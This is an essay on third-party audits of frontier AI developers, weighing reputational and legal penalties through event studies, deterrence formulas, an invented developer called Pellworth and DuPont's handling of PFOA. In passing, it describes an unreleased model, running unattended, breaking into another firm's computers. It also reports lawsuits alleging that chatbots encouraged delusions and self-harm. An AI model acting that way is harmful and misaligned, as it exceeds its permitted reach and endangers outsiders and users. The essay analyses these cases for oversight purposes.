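# Auditing AI companies: how outside checks can catch harm that the profit motive does not deter

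## What an audit is, and which conduct it is meant to catch

In a third-party audit of an AI company, an independent outsider checks the company's claims, systems and practices against stated criteria, using information that the company does not publish. Financial auditors check company accounts this way, and other specialists check food and consumer goods, but AI developers have been audited much less. The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), an overview of American bills and plans, reports that legislators, advocacy groups and parts of the industry now want more of these audits. It also warns that nobody has yet settled how to assess AI systems well.

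The case for audits starts with who bears the harm. An externality is a cost that falls on people outside a transaction, so it does not appear in the company's accounts. Helbling (2010), in *What Are Externalities?*, counts externalities among the main reasons governments intervene in the economy. Suppose an AI agent deletes a customer's files. The customer can demand a refund or leave. Customers, investors, suppliers and employees are all counterparties, meaning they do business with the company. But suppose a criminal uses the same AI to write an attack that shuts down a hospital's computers. The hospital may never have bought anything from the company, in which case it has no business to withdraw.

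### How a frontier developer works

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Each law on the subject sets its own threshold. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for audits of these companies, counts any model as frontier if its general performance is within a year of the best.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, describes how developers build such a model. They first collect and clean vast amounts of text, images and other data. In pre-training, tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips run for weeks or months to adjust the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. Developers then use worked examples and rewards to shape the model's behaviour, a stage called post-training, and alternate between this stage and testing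 until they are satisfied with the results. Finally, engineers build the model into a product with filters, tools and an interface. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

A company's staff usually use a model before its public release, often for weeks or months, to write code and run experiments. Outsiders know little about how companies build and safeguard advanced models, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that they know especially little about systems used only inside the company.

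Developers write and publish two kinds of document about the safety of their models. A safety framework, which US state laws call a frontier AI framework, sets out how the developer promises to assess and limit severe risks. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared safety frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. It found that they tend to include timetables for testing and conditions for halting development if a dangerous capability turns up before the safeguards are ready. A system card comes out with a particular model and gives the developer's own account of what it did, including the model's test results and risks.

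### Criteria, evidence and controls

In *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), the international standards body ISO defines an audit as a systematic, independent and documented process of gathering objective evidence and judging how far it meets the audit criteria. The criteria are the rules or standards the auditor checks the company against. If a company's policy lets twenty people copy a model's weights but the access list has sixty names, the policy is the criterion, the list is the evidence, and the mismatch is a finding.

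Audit criteria can come from a law or a published standard, but ISO also accepts the audited organisation's own policies. This matters in AI, where the developer's safety framework may be the most detailed rule there is. But a company that promises little will pass easily. Brundage and colleagues imagine a developer that claims only to have thought about safety before deploying its system. Confirming that claim would be of little use, so they want auditors to apply the industry's informal best practices as well.

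Internal controls are a company's own procedures for making sure that its staff follow its rules. COSO, an American committee that publishes guidance on the subject, defines internal control as a process that the board, management and other staff carry out to provide "reasonable assurance" about operations, reporting and compliance. A software lock that keeps employees out of a new model until the testing team signs off is an internal control. An auditor who has confirmed that the lock works does not need to check every model by hand. But because the company controls the lock, a chief executive in a hurry can probably get someone to open it before the testing team signs off.

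A company or system is auditable if an outsider can check claims about it against evidence the company cannot easily fake or withhold. An honest company may still not be auditable. For example, if nobody recorded when staff first used a model, the company cannot prove that it tested the model before then.

Sources disagree over who counts as a third party. *Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025) reserves the term for reviewers who have no contract with the company under review, and classes an auditor the company hires as a second party. ISO uses "second party" for customers and others with an interest in the company, and "third party" for independent certifiers and regulators. The stricter definition in *Going pro?* would exclude much of what is now called third-party work on AI because, as Brundage and colleagues point out, developers that share non-public information with outsiders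 typically do so under private contracts. Groves and colleagues concede that the distinction blurs in practice. The test in *Assessing AI* (Bogen, 2025) seems more useful. It considers how much control the developer has over which systems are examined, what the assessor may ask, and the publication of the answers.

### How an audit differs from other checks

Bogen also complains that people use "audit", "evaluation", "assurance" and "red-teaming" (attacking a system to find its faults) as if they were interchangeable. The confusion does the most damage with capability tests, which measure what a model can do, such as whether it can help a novice make a dangerous virus. In *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, Buck distinguishes assessors who generate new facts from assessors who analyse evidence. METR and the UK's AI Security Institute generate facts when they test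 a model for dangerous capabilities. METR analysed evidence when it reviewed a report by the developer Anthropic on the risk of sabotage by its models. Buck thinks the two jobs need quite different skills, and finds it strange that the literature on auditing, including Brundage and colleagues, so often treats them as the same.

An audit can include capability tests, and often should. But a test alone cannot establish whether the company ran it before staff started using the model, or whether anybody acted on the result. Testing also doesn't become an audit just because outsiders take part. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, notes that developers sometimes bring in outsiders mainly to add expertise or staff during busy periods of testing, and that this work is less about checking the company's safety claims.

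With public disclosure, the company chooses what to reveal. Brundage and colleagues observe that published material rarely gives the exact conditions of a test, and rarely lets a reader tell whether the company softened or withheld a bad result. Some of this secrecy is reasonable, because a full account of how a model might assist a weapons programme would help people trying to build weapons. An auditor can read the sensitive material and publish only a conclusion, but readers then have to take that conclusion on trust. Buck calls this "evidence-laundering", without meaning it as an insult.

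Audits are harder to distinguish from government inspections, and ISO classes statutory and regulatory audits as third-party audits. The two differ mostly in power. An inspector acts for the state and can demand entry and documents where a statute allows it, while a private auditor has only the access that a contract or an audit law grants. Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors and leave enforcement to governments. They argue that private firms can pay for scarce expertise and grow faster, and that spreading authority among them makes politically motivated investigations less likely. One can fairly question whether an auditor paid by the company is more independent than a civil servant.

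An audit can begin without any suspicion of wrongdoing. The auditor checks whether a sample of ordinary records meets the audit's criteria. A criminal investigation, by contrast, begins with a suspected offence. Police can search premises and seize records, and a prosecutor must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. Auditors have a narrower job than guaranteeing the absence of fraud, which is what the public often expects of them. Accountants call this difference the expectations gap. For AI, Brundage and colleagues propose a scale called the AI Assurance Levels. Only its top level would rule out serious deception by the company, and they do not think anyone can reach it yet.

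### Five kinds of conduct

Brundage and colleagues group the risks by how harm comes about: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the system, failures of information security, and social effects such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. Grouping them by what the company does is more useful for working out what the profit motive deters, because a company can change its conduct in response to a penalty or an audit.

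| Conduct | Example | Who bears the harm | Can an outsider see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skipping promised tests | Staff start using a model before anyone has run the weapons test that company policy requires | Mostly strangers, if the model turns out to be dangerous | No; the finished product looks the same |
| Misreporting results | A system card gives the safest of ten test runs and omits the other nine | Customers and investors who rely on the card, and strangers | Rarely; outsiders can repeat some tests, but only on the released version |
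| Weak security | Hundreds of employees can copy the model's weights to a laptop | The company, users whose data leaks, and the victims of whoever steals the model | Seldom, until somebody breaks in |
| Risky use of unreleased models | An unreleased model runs overnight on company servers with no one monitoring it | The company and its staff, and strangers if the model reaches outside systems | Almost never |
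| Harmful product design | A companion chatbot keeps lonely teenagers talking although staff know that some get worse | Users, their families and sometimes bystanders | Partly; the behaviour is public, but what the company knew is not |

Skipping a test is wrong, but whether it does harm depends on what the test would have found. Often the model would have passed, so nobody suffers and nobody complains. A manager who has skipped three tests without incident may sincerely believe that the fourth is a waste of money.

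A company's internal use of its models is the hardest conduct to observe. Brundage and colleagues stress that harm can arise even if a model never becomes part of a product, so they want auditors to examine the whole organisation, including its computing hardware and decision-making. An outsider who tests only the public chatbot will learn nothing about a more capable model that the company keeps to itself.

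Product design is at the other end, since anyone can open the app. Companion apps have tens of millions of users, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites early evidence that a small share of these users show increased loneliness and less contact with other people. Outside researchers can study that at least roughly without the company's help, but they can't see whether an employee had pointed it out in an internal memo years earlier.

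### Pellworth, an invented company

Suppose a frontier developer called Pellworth has promised in its safety framework to test every new model for dangerous capabilities before using it internally. A new model is ready, and skipping the tests would save Pellworth $40 million in computing power, specialists' time and delays to its researchers' work.

The timing in Pellworth's promise is also an issue for real companies. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a scorecard of AI developers, recommends that OpenAI evaluate the risks of internal deployment before broad internal use.

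Suppose Pellworth skips the tests, and its researchers can use the model that afternoon. Customers don't notice because they don't have the model yet. Some months later, Pellworth prepares a public release, finally runs a few tests, and publishes the results in a system card that looks like any other. If the model was harmless, the matter ends there. But if it broke into another firm's computers while running unattended, the victims have never dealt with Pellworth and may not find out where the intrusion came from.

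Five things must all go right for an audit to make Pellworth run the tests.

1. Access. The auditor needs the test logs and the records of when staff first used the model. With only the system card to go on, the auditor knows no more than a journalist does.
2. Detection. The auditor has to compare the dates and see that the tests came late or not at all. If Pellworth trained five models that year and the auditor sampled two, the one that matters may not be among them.
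3. Honest reporting. The auditor has to write down what the records show, even if Pellworth pays the fee and can hire a different firm next year.
4. Criteria. The conduct has to breach something. If the framework had promised tests "before release", Pellworth would have kept its word.
5. Consequence. Pellworth has to lose more than it gained. If its directors read the report, express regret and keep the $40 million, skipping the tests was still the profitable choice.

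## Which harms cost a company money and which do not

Even if nobody audits Pellworth, skipping its tests may cost it money, because the people it deals with can react. The economist Jonathan Karpoff has studied the cost of such reactions to companies since the early 1990s. In his account, a good reputation mostly means good terms. Customers buy without inspecting every delivery, lenders charge less interest, and suppliers ship before they are paid. When misconduct comes to light, these groups protect themselves by changing their terms, which lowers the company's value. That fall in value, excluding fines and damages, is the reputational loss.

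A bank that learns a borrower faked its accounts will charge more interest, even if nobody is outraged, because the loan is riskier than the bank thought.

If reputation works this way, a company should lose very little of it by harming people who do no business with it. Karpoff, Lott and Rankine (1999), in *Environmental Violations, Legal Penalties, and Reputation Costs*, give the example of an electroplating firm that dumps toxic chemicals into a storm sewer. The dumping harms fishermen downstream, but they aren't customers, so they can't punish the firm by taking their business elsewhere. The firm's customers could, but they have no direct reason to, because the dumping doesn't make the plating worse.

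This affects how large fines should be. The economist Gary Becker's theory of penalties, which Karpoff and his co-authors use, holds that the total penalty a company expects, legal and reputational together, should equal the cost of its offence to society. If the dumping costs the fishermen $1 million and customers keep buying as before, the legal penalty has to be the full $1 million. If the firm had instead cheated its customers out of $1 million, lost sales would make up part of the penalty, and the legal part could be smaller.

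### How economists measure a lost reputation

Companies do not list their reputation in their accounts, so economists infer its loss from share prices, using a method called an event study. They find the day on which news of the misconduct broke and estimate how the share would have moved without it. The difference between the actual and the estimated movement is the abnormal return:

abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

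Here β is how much the share usually moves for each 1% move in the market, and α is its usual return when the market is flat. Economists estimate both from the months before the news. If a share with a β of 1 and an α of 0 falls 6% on a day when the market falls 1%, its abnormal return is −5%.

That 5% includes the fines and lawsuits investors expect as well as the damage to reputation. When the misconduct is false accounting, the value also falls because investors learn that the company was never worth what they had paid. Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008), in *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, call this part of the drop the readjustment effect. In their example, a company has assets of $100 and investors value it at one and a half times its assets, so it is worth $150. The managers invent another $10 of assets, and the value rises to $165. When the truth comes out, the value falls by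 $15 even if nobody fines the company or trusts it any less. Suppose the value drops by $55 in total, and investors expect $5 in fines and settlements. Subtracting the $15 and the $5 leaves a reputational loss of $35.

Karpoff and his co-authors applied this to real cases. They collected all 585 enforcement actions that American federal authorities began between 1978 and 2002 over false accounts and poor accounting controls, and had enough data to break down the losses of 384 companies. Those companies' shares fell by an average of 38% over the announcements in each case, and together the companies lost $152.5 billion.

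| Part of the loss | Amount | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Fines | $5.0 billion | 3.3% |
| Settlements of shareholders' lawsuits | $8.6 billion | 5.6% |
| Readjustment to the true accounts | $37.4 billion | 24.5% |
| Reputational loss (the remainder) | $101.5 billion | 66.6% |

The reputational loss was about seven and a half times the legal penalties. For every dollar by which a company had inflated its value, it lost that dollar, another 36 cents in legal penalties and $2.71 in reputation. False accounting is therefore expensive for the companies that get caught, even though the fines alone make it look as if they got away with it.

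The last row of the table calls for a little caution because it is a remainder, so it includes everything the economists did not subtract. Karpoff and colleagues deliberately count the managers' time spent on the investigation and the cost of new controls as reputational loss, although neither has much to do with trust. They argue that their other choices push the estimate down. For instance, 190 of the 384 companies failed or left the stock exchange before their cases ended, so any later losses are missing. A few very large companies also dominate the totals. The average loss was $397 million and the median was $21 million, although reputation makes up an even larger share of the loss when measured by medians.

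### The same method applied to pollution

Karpoff's account predicts a large loss when a company issues false financial statements, because they directly deceive investors, who are counterparties. Pollution mostly harms people who do no business with the company. In *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005) found that companies lost significant market value when news of a violation broke, but that the loss was about the size of the legal penalties. They concluded that the law does most to discipline polluters and that reputation does little.

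*The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, as summarized by the investment firm Mirova, covers 478 violations between 1980 and 2000 and measures abnormal returns over two days around the first press report. Share prices fell by an average of 1.69% when the first report was of allegations. In the 148 cases where the company's eventual payment could be documented, legal penalties averaged 2.26% of the company's market value, while the average share loss was 0.62%.

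The shares lost less value than the companies paid in penalties, and the gap is wider than "about the same size" suggests. If damage to reputation added to the fine, we would expect the share loss to be the larger figure. Investors may have expected some of the penalties before the first report, which would explain the gap. When the economists left out cases that the press first reported at settlement, reputation accounted for about a fifth of the share loss, and even that was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Companies with larger fines or damage awards lost more market value. The type of harm made no clear difference.

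*Reputational penalties for environmental violations* (Brady, Evans and Wehrly, 2019) reproduced the original result and then ran the same analysis on more recent data. Share prices fell by less than before, and the reputational part was still insignificant on average, even though social media had arrived and more investors cared about sustainability. Legal penalties had grown in dollars but shrunk relative to the companies' value. An undergraduate thesis on the same question, *Investor Assessment of Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Brady, 2018), suggests that share prices react less because investors now pay more attention and violations surprise them less. That may be right, but the relatively smaller penalties seem to explain the change just as well.

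In *Shareholders and the environment*, Capelle-Blancard, Desroziers and Scholtens (2021) reviewed more than 100 event studies of environmental news, including industrial accidents, lawsuits and changes in regulation. After harmful events, share prices fell by about 2% on average, often temporarily, and the median fall was 0.6%. They judge these falls far too small to discipline companies.

### A direct test in Britain

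Accounting fraud and pollution differ in many ways besides the victim. The companies are in different industries and face different regulators, and a company that fakes its accounts may have worse managers. A better test would compare similar companies under the same regulator that differ only in whom they harmed.

*Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (Armour, Mayer and Polo, 2017) came fairly close to this. Between 2001 and 2011, British financial regulators normally kept an investigation secret until it was over, then announced the offence and the penalty together. That removes much of the guesswork in the American studies, where news can come out over several years and private lawsuits often follow. Armour and his co-authors started with 341 announcements and dropped those that involved individuals or unlisted companies, had leaked, or coincided with other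 news, which left 40.

In 26 of the 40 cases, the company had wronged its customers or investors, for example by selling them unsuitable financial products or announcing bad news late. Shares in these companies fell by an average of 2.62% over three days. In the other 14 cases, the victims were outsiders, for example because a bank had neglected its checks for money laundering or a firm had traded shares to move their price. Shares in these companies rose by an average of 0.24%, which is statistically no different from zero. The difference between the two groups was significant. Across all 40 cases, shareholders lost about nine times what the company had to pay.

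Fourteen cases is a small sample, and seven of them were failures to report transactions properly. Under any theory, investors would not react to a paperwork offence that did little harm. Armour and colleagues also mention a large study of corporate lawsuits that found smaller reputational losses than earlier work had, possibly because it included milder cases. Still, I know of no simpler explanation of the pattern than Karpoff's.

 

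*Regulatory sanctions and reputational damage in financial markets*, the same economists' plain-language VoxEU summary of their research, argues that fines should be much greater when the victims are outsiders, because the market adds no penalty of its own in those cases.

Companies seem to know whose opinion matters financially. In *Reputation-Building Actions After Corporate Social Irresponsibility*, Cai, Raghunandan and colleagues (2024) classified 21,932 press releases from before and after serious violations of environmental, labour and consumer safety laws. After a violation, companies did more to repair their reputations, but typically not with the people they had harmed. They appealed to consumers whatever the offence. Share prices rose in response to actions aimed at shareholders and customers, but not in response to actions aimed at other groups.

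All these studies measure what investors expect a company to lose, not the harm itself. A spill that ruins a fishery but costs the polluter nothing would count as zero. The studies also cover only misconduct that became public, at companies with traded shares. And the subtraction does not cleanly separate legal losses from reputational ones. Iacobucci (2014), in *On the Interaction between Legal and Reputational Sanctions*, argues that the two are not independent. For example, a heavy fine may persuade customers that the offence was serious, in which case some of the reputational loss would not occur without the fine.

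### Which AI harms come back to the developer

Unreliable answers cost an AI company money because customers notice them. A law firm whose AI model invents court cases will complain and then cancel its subscription. Developers therefore have a strong commercial reason to reduce such errors, and an auditor who spent most of the budget checking for them would duplicate work that customers do for free.

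Fraud can harm people who are not the developer's customers. If a criminal uses a model to imitate a woman's grandson on the telephone and empties her savings account, the developer loses no revenue from her, and the criminal has reason to keep paying for the model. Safeguards against this sort of misuse can even lose the developer business, because filters that stop criminals also refuse some honest requests.

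The theft of a model costs its developer money but can also harm other people. The developer loses something that cost it hundreds of millions of dollars to build, so it will pay for some security without anyone telling it to. But it has no financial reason to spend more than its own loss would justify, even if a thief could use the model to do ten times as much damage to strangers.

Most victims of a catastrophic accident would probably be strangers too, because most people are not customers of any particular developer. Pellworth's unattended model caused a smaller harm of this kind when it broke into another firm's computers.

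### ChatGPT and Character.AI

The events of 2026 suggest that the profit motive only partly deters harm to users, even though users deal with the company directly. In October, eight US state attorneys general sued OpenAI over its chatbot ChatGPT, after Florida sued in June. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, 2026) reports that they accuse the company of presenting ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. According to the complaints, the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI also faces more than a dozen private suits. The company says it has built strong protections for younger users and wants to work with the states on industry-wide rules.

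The companion chatbot service Character.AI announced its bankruptcy two days before the eight states sued. Futurism (2026) reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* that investors had once valued it at more than $1 billion and that it had faced lawsuits over the deaths of users who were minors. In December a buyer won the platform at auction with a bid of just over $32 million, subject to court approval, and the service would keep running, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (Character.AI, 2026).

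So harm to users can become very expensive, although the bankruptcy may have had other main causes. Little of this pressure comes through Karpoff's mechanism, in which customers notice a bad deal and leave. Someone with a delusion that a chatbot encouraged will find it hard to notice the harm. A lonely teenager may use the app more as things get worse, which looks like success on the company's charts. The parents would object, but they may not know, and often they are not the customers.

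That left the job to courts and state governments, which act after the harm. The eight states sued almost four years after ChatGPT's launch. For the families who sued Character.AI, any loss to the company came too late to change the product's design.

### When safety pays anyway

Reasonable arguments suggest that the profit motive deters more harm than this account implies. In their 1999 paper, Karpoff and colleagues describe several ways that polluting could cost a company money. A waste company that breaks the rules may struggle to find a town that will accept its next incinerator. Customers may boycott a polluter, and employees may want higher pay to work for one. Customers may also conclude that a company that falsifies its environmental records is cutting corners on its products.

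Each of these has a counterpart in AI. A developer needs permission to build data centres. Its best researchers are scarce, and many could find another job within weeks if they thought their employer reckless. Banks and hospitals that buy AI have their own regulators and lawyers, and can demand security guarantees in the contract. If a developer were found to have faked its safety tests, these customers might well doubt its other test results.

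Event studies have already measured these effects for pollution. If investors had expected a boycott or an exodus of staff, the company's market value would have fallen by more than the fine, but on average economists could not detect any extra loss. AI developers may be more exposed to these effects than electroplating firms, particularly when harm to a stranger reveals a fault in the product. An agent that breaks into a stranger's computers might break into a customer's next, so the customer has a selfish reason to care. The telephone fraud gives customers no such reason, because the model did exactly what its user asked.

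The possibility that a single disaster would destroy the company is probably the best commercial reason for a developer to worry about harming strangers, and it works when the danger is large enough. Suppose Pellworth is worth $20 billion. Skipping the tests saves $40 million, or one five-hundredth of that. If the owners believe that skipping them adds a 1-in-100 chance of ruin, they expect to lose $200 million by doing so, and the tests are worth paying for.

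But suppose the added chance is 1 in 1,000, and the disaster would cost other people $500 billion. The expected harm to others is $500 million. Pellworth cannot lose more than everything it has, so its own expected loss is $20 million, and skipping the tests is still the profitable choice.

Even a disaster does not always ruin a company. Capelle-Blancard and colleagues describe the collapse of a mining dam at Brumadinho, Brazil, in January 2019, which killed more than 250 people. The dam's operator, Vale, was the world's largest producer of iron ore and had already been involved in a similar disaster.

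Competition between developers could make safety more profitable if customers knew which developer was safer, since unhappy customers can switch to a rival. But Pellworth's system card looks like everyone else's, and customers can much more easily see whose model is more capable and whose came out first. If Pellworth spends two months on tests and its rival does not, some customers will sign with the rival in the meantime. Researchers who resign in protest may find that the other employers who can use their skills are also rushing to release models.

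The fear of disaster also becomes a weaker deterrent. If Pellworth's directors think a competitor will soon release an equally dangerous model, they may decide that holding back would lose them the market and protect nobody. If a disaster does happen, governments may well restrict every developer, including the careful ones. Competitors would then bear part of the losses from Pellworth's carelessness and, like the fishermen, they are not customers who could take their business elsewhere.

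## How detection, delay and the size of penalties decide whether harm pays

If customers have no reason to punish a company that harms strangers, fines and lawsuits have to do it. How well they deter harm depends on their size, the chance that anyone finds out, and how long the company can put off paying.

Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, treated offenders as people who do sums. Somebody commits an offence if they expect to get more from it than from spending the same time and money on something else. What they expect depends on the gain, the chance of conviction and the punishment. Becker's basic model leaves out delay, which matters a lot to a company because money it does not have to pay yet can earn a return. With delay included, a company that cares only about money will hold back if

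p × F / (1 + r)^t > G

- G is the gain, meaning whatever the company earns or saves by the harmful conduct.
- p is the detection probability, the chance that somebody discovers the conduct and proves it.
- F is the penalty, meaning everything the company then loses: fines, damages and reputational loss.
- t is the number of years between the conduct and the payment.
- r is the return the company can earn on its money each year. At 10%, Pellworth needs only $62 million today to cover a $100 million penalty in five years.

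Pellworth saves $40 million by skipping its tests. Suppose the law caps the fine at $3 million and no customer leaves. Even if an inspector always catches Pellworth and collects the fine immediately, the company comes out $37 million ahead, so better detection cannot make skipping the tests unprofitable. To deter Pellworth, the penalty has to exceed $80 million if the chance of detection is 50%, and $400 million if it is 10%. If Pellworth can also put off paying for five years, the $400 million rises to $644 million.

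Becker noticed that if offenders care only about the average outcome, a government can halve the chance of conviction, double the fine, and deter just as many people. Police and courts are expensive, while a fine only moves money from one person to another. The cheapest policy would then be to catch very few offenders and fine them heavily, and auditors would be a waste of money. Becker also reported that people with experience of the courts generally think certainty deters more than severity, and that data on seven serious crimes in the United States mostly supported this. His explanation, that criminals like taking risks, may be true of car thieves, but huge, rare penalties work badly on companies for other reasons.

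The formula can also be too pessimistic. Cason and Ganghadaran (2006) begin an experimental study of compliance by noting that many firms obey tax, safety and environmental rules even though audits are rare and penalties low, which simple models of enforcement have trouble explaining. One possible reason is that a firm caught today may face tougher treatment later, which a calculation for a single offence leaves out. Many managers presumably also think they should obey the law. The formula is most useful for finding out whether a company would still behave well if its managers cared only about money.

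### When the harm is larger than the company

In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) analysed what happens when those who cause harm cannot pay for it. Someone with $30,000 will treat an accident that costs others $100,000 the same as one that costs others $30,000, because either one would take everything they have. In the formula, F can never be larger than what the company owns.

Shavell's larger example is an electric utility with assets of $100 million that is considering building a nuclear plant. An accident could cost billions. The utility may build a plant that is not worth the risk and then spend too little on safety. Pellworth, worth $20 billion, was in the same position with its $500 billion disaster.

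Under strict liability, a company pays whenever it causes an accident, while under a negligence rule it pays only if it was careless. Shavell found that negligence gives a company with limited assets the stronger reason to be careful, because taking proper care frees it from liability altogether. Say that a disaster would wipe out the whole $20 billion, and that its chance is 2 in 1,000 if Pellworth runs its tests and 3 in 1,000 if it does not. Under strict liability, testing cuts Pellworth's expected loss from $60 million to $40 million, and the $20 million saved is less than the tests cost. Under negligence, testing cuts the expected loss from $60 million to nothing, so Pellworth runs the tests.

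But a negligence rule works only if the court can find out how careful the company was. An auditor who records at the time whether Pellworth ran the tests would make this much easier to prove.

Liability insurance could also help, but companies with few assets have little reason to buy it. If Shavell's person with $30,000 buys cover for the full $100,000, 70% of the premium pays for losses that would otherwise have fallen on the victims. Shavell (2005) later examined laws that require people to hold minimum assets or insurance before they do something dangerous. Even compulsory insurance can backfire if the insurer cannot see how careful its customer is, because the customer pays the same premium either way and has less to lose from an accident.

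### DuPont's choice in 1984

Outsiders rarely learn what a company knew when it decided to keep doing harm. But lawsuits against the chemical company DuPont made thousands of internal documents public, and Shapira and Zingales (2026) used them in *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?* to reconstruct the costs and benefits of one of the company's decisions.

From 1951 to 2013, DuPont used the chemical PFOA to make Teflon, the non-stick coating. Its plant in West Virginia released PFOA into the air, the Ohio River and unmarked landfills. By the early 1960s, the company's chief toxicologist had found that PFOA enlarged the livers of rats and rabbits. By the end of the 1970s, DuPont knew that it does not break down in the environment and builds up in human blood. In 1981 its supplier, 3M, reported that the unborn young of exposed rats had defects of the eyes and nostrils. DuPont then monitored the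 babies of seven women who worked with PFOA, and two of the babies had defects in the same places. The company moved its female workers out of the unit but did not tell the authorities or the plant's neighbours.

In 1984, DuPont employees quietly collected tap water from their homes and from public fountains, and laboratory tests found PFOA in it. The heads of the company's nine business units met that May to choose among three options.

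| Option | Cost to DuPont, in 1984 value | Harm to the neighbours, in 1984 value |
|---|---|---|
| Stop using PFOA | About $1.1 billion in lost profits | None from new emissions |
| Keep using it, but build an incinerator to limit emissions | $18.8 million | Small, if the incinerator worked as planned |
| Keep using it and change nothing | Nothing at first; about $100 million if caught | At least $369 million |

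The managers knew that the medical and legal departments favoured stopping. They chose to change nothing, and production more than doubled.

The figure for lost profits comes from DuPont's own estimate that replacing PFOA would endanger $100 million to $200 million a year. The incinerator would have cost $1 million to build and $1 million a year to run. Shapira and Zingales deliberately kept their estimate of harm low by counting only medical bills and deaths from six diseases among the 70,000 people with the most contaminated water. They left out pain, damage to the environment and everyone who lived further away. Even so, the incinerator would have prevented harm worth about twenty times what it cost, while allowing DuPont to keep making Teflon.

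Between 1997 and 2017, DuPont paid or committed about $1.1 billion over PFOA. Most of this was roughly $470 million in 2005, which included the cost of a health study and medical monitoring, and $670 million in 2017 to settle 3,500 lawsuits. Shapira and Zingales converted these payments to 1984 values at 9.8% a year, the interest rate on safe government debt at the time. At that rate, the 2005 payments were worth about $66 million and the larger 2017 settlement about $31 million. For shareholders in 1984, when the managers met, the penalties of more than $1 billion were therefore worth about $100 million in total.

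Shapira and Zingales sometimes shorten this to say that $1 billion paid in 2017 equals $100 million in 1984. That understates their point, because $1 billion paid entirely in 2017, discounted at 9.8% a year, would have been worth only $46 million in 1984.

They then calculated that, leaving reputation aside, spending about $19 million to avoid a $100 million penalty made sense only if DuPont thought the chance of paying it was above 19%. Below that, polluting was more profitable for shareholders, even if the managers had foreseen every payment exactly.

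Was the chance really below 19%? In 1991 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) briefly let chemical companies report risks late without the full penalty. It received 11,000 reports, four times as many as in the previous fifteen years together, so companies had evidently been keeping a great deal to themselves. Shapira and Zingales also list four strokes of luck that helped the victims:

- Their lawyer, Robert Bilott, normally defended chemical companies and knew what to look for.
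- DuPont's own lawyers had written frank emails without realising that a court could obtain them.
- West Virginia's highest court had just allowed people exposed to a dangerous substance to claim the cost of medical monitoring before they fell ill.
- Bilott's team used settlement money to pay residents $400 each for a blood test and an interview, which produced a health study of about 65,000 people.

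If each of these had a 50% chance and they were independent, the chance of all four was about 6%.

This last argument is the weakest part of the case. Almost any discovery looks like a string of coincidences in hindsight, and the pollution might have been discovered in other ways. Some of the four coincidences also did more to raise the eventual payment than to reveal the pollution. The 19% figure depends on the unusually high interest rates of 1984. Discounted at 5% a year, the same payments would have been worth about $300 million in 1984, and DuPont would have needed to be much more confident of not being caught to expect a profit from polluting.

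Shapira and Zingales acknowledge that they don't know what probability the managers had in mind, and they make no claim about how common such cases are. They picked DuPont because a respected company with a reputation to lose should have been easy to deter. The documents do not clearly show that senior managers consciously decided to harm anyone. The memo on the 1984 meeting recorded a consensus that long exposure to low levels was harmless, although the memo left out key facts. So the calculation makes it likely that polluting paid, but it doesn't prove that anyone at DuPont had made the same calculation.

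### Why lawsuits, regulators and reputation failed together

At DuPont, lawsuits, regulation and reputation all depended on information that hardly anyone outside the company and 3M had. This made it harder for them to cover for each other. When outsiders have such information, victims can still sue if a regulator is too friendly with an industry, and bad publicity can still hurt a company at once if the lawsuits drag on.

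People cannot sue over a chemical they have never heard of. The first case began only after a farming family near the plant saw their cattle die. Even when victims find out, a company can offer them more money to keep quiet, and most victims and their lawyers have little reason to refuse.

The regulators knew little more than the victims. A 1976 American law presumed that chemicals already on the market, including PFOA, were safe, and the EPA could not order tests without evidence of a substantial risk. In practice that evidence had to come from the manufacturer. DuPont used several names for PFOA in its reports, which made the reports hard to connect. When it found PFOA near the plant at levels above its own guideline of 1 part per billion, it raised the guideline to 150. A company that writes its own audit criteria can change them in the same way when it fails to meet them. DuPont also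 hired former regulators, including two senior people from the EPA, to deal with their old colleagues.

Reputation does little to deter polluters, and the delay weakened that deterrent further. By 2003, when the press began to cover the case seriously, 19 of the 29 directors from 1984 had died or retired. Shapira and Zingales searched the news coverage and found no sign that it had damaged the executives behind the decision. The local press, which depended on DuPont for advertising, attacked the victims and their lawyers instead.

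AI developers, like DuPont, hold most of the evidence about their own conduct. But the delay may well be shorter. A cancer can take decades to appear, while if an AI agent breaks into a company's computers, the company may notice within days, even if it cannot tell whose agent it was.

### How a heavier penalty can lead to more concealment

The obvious remedy is to raise the penalty. But a company can respond to a larger F by working harder to lower p.

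DuPont's managers expected serious trouble over PFOA, which one internal description called the company's biggest legal issue, but they did not clean up. A company lawyer held workshops on what employees should avoid writing down. In 1991, DuPont's scientists asked for money to study the effects of exposure, and the executives decided to "do the study after we are sued". When DuPont circulated a memo about the chemical's effects in 1994, it numbered the copies and collected them for shredding.

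Pellworth can make the same sort of choice. Suppose it could spend $5 million on keeping its records vague, and that this would cut the chance of detection from 50% to 10%. With a fine of $3 million, vague records would save an expected $1.2 million, so they wouldn't be worth the money. With a penalty of $100 million, they would save an expected $40 million. That penalty would deter a company with clear records, which would expect to lose $50 million by skipping the tests. Pellworth would expect to lose only $15 million, including the $5 million spent on vagueness, so it would still skip them. The penalty would have to exceed $350 million to deter it.

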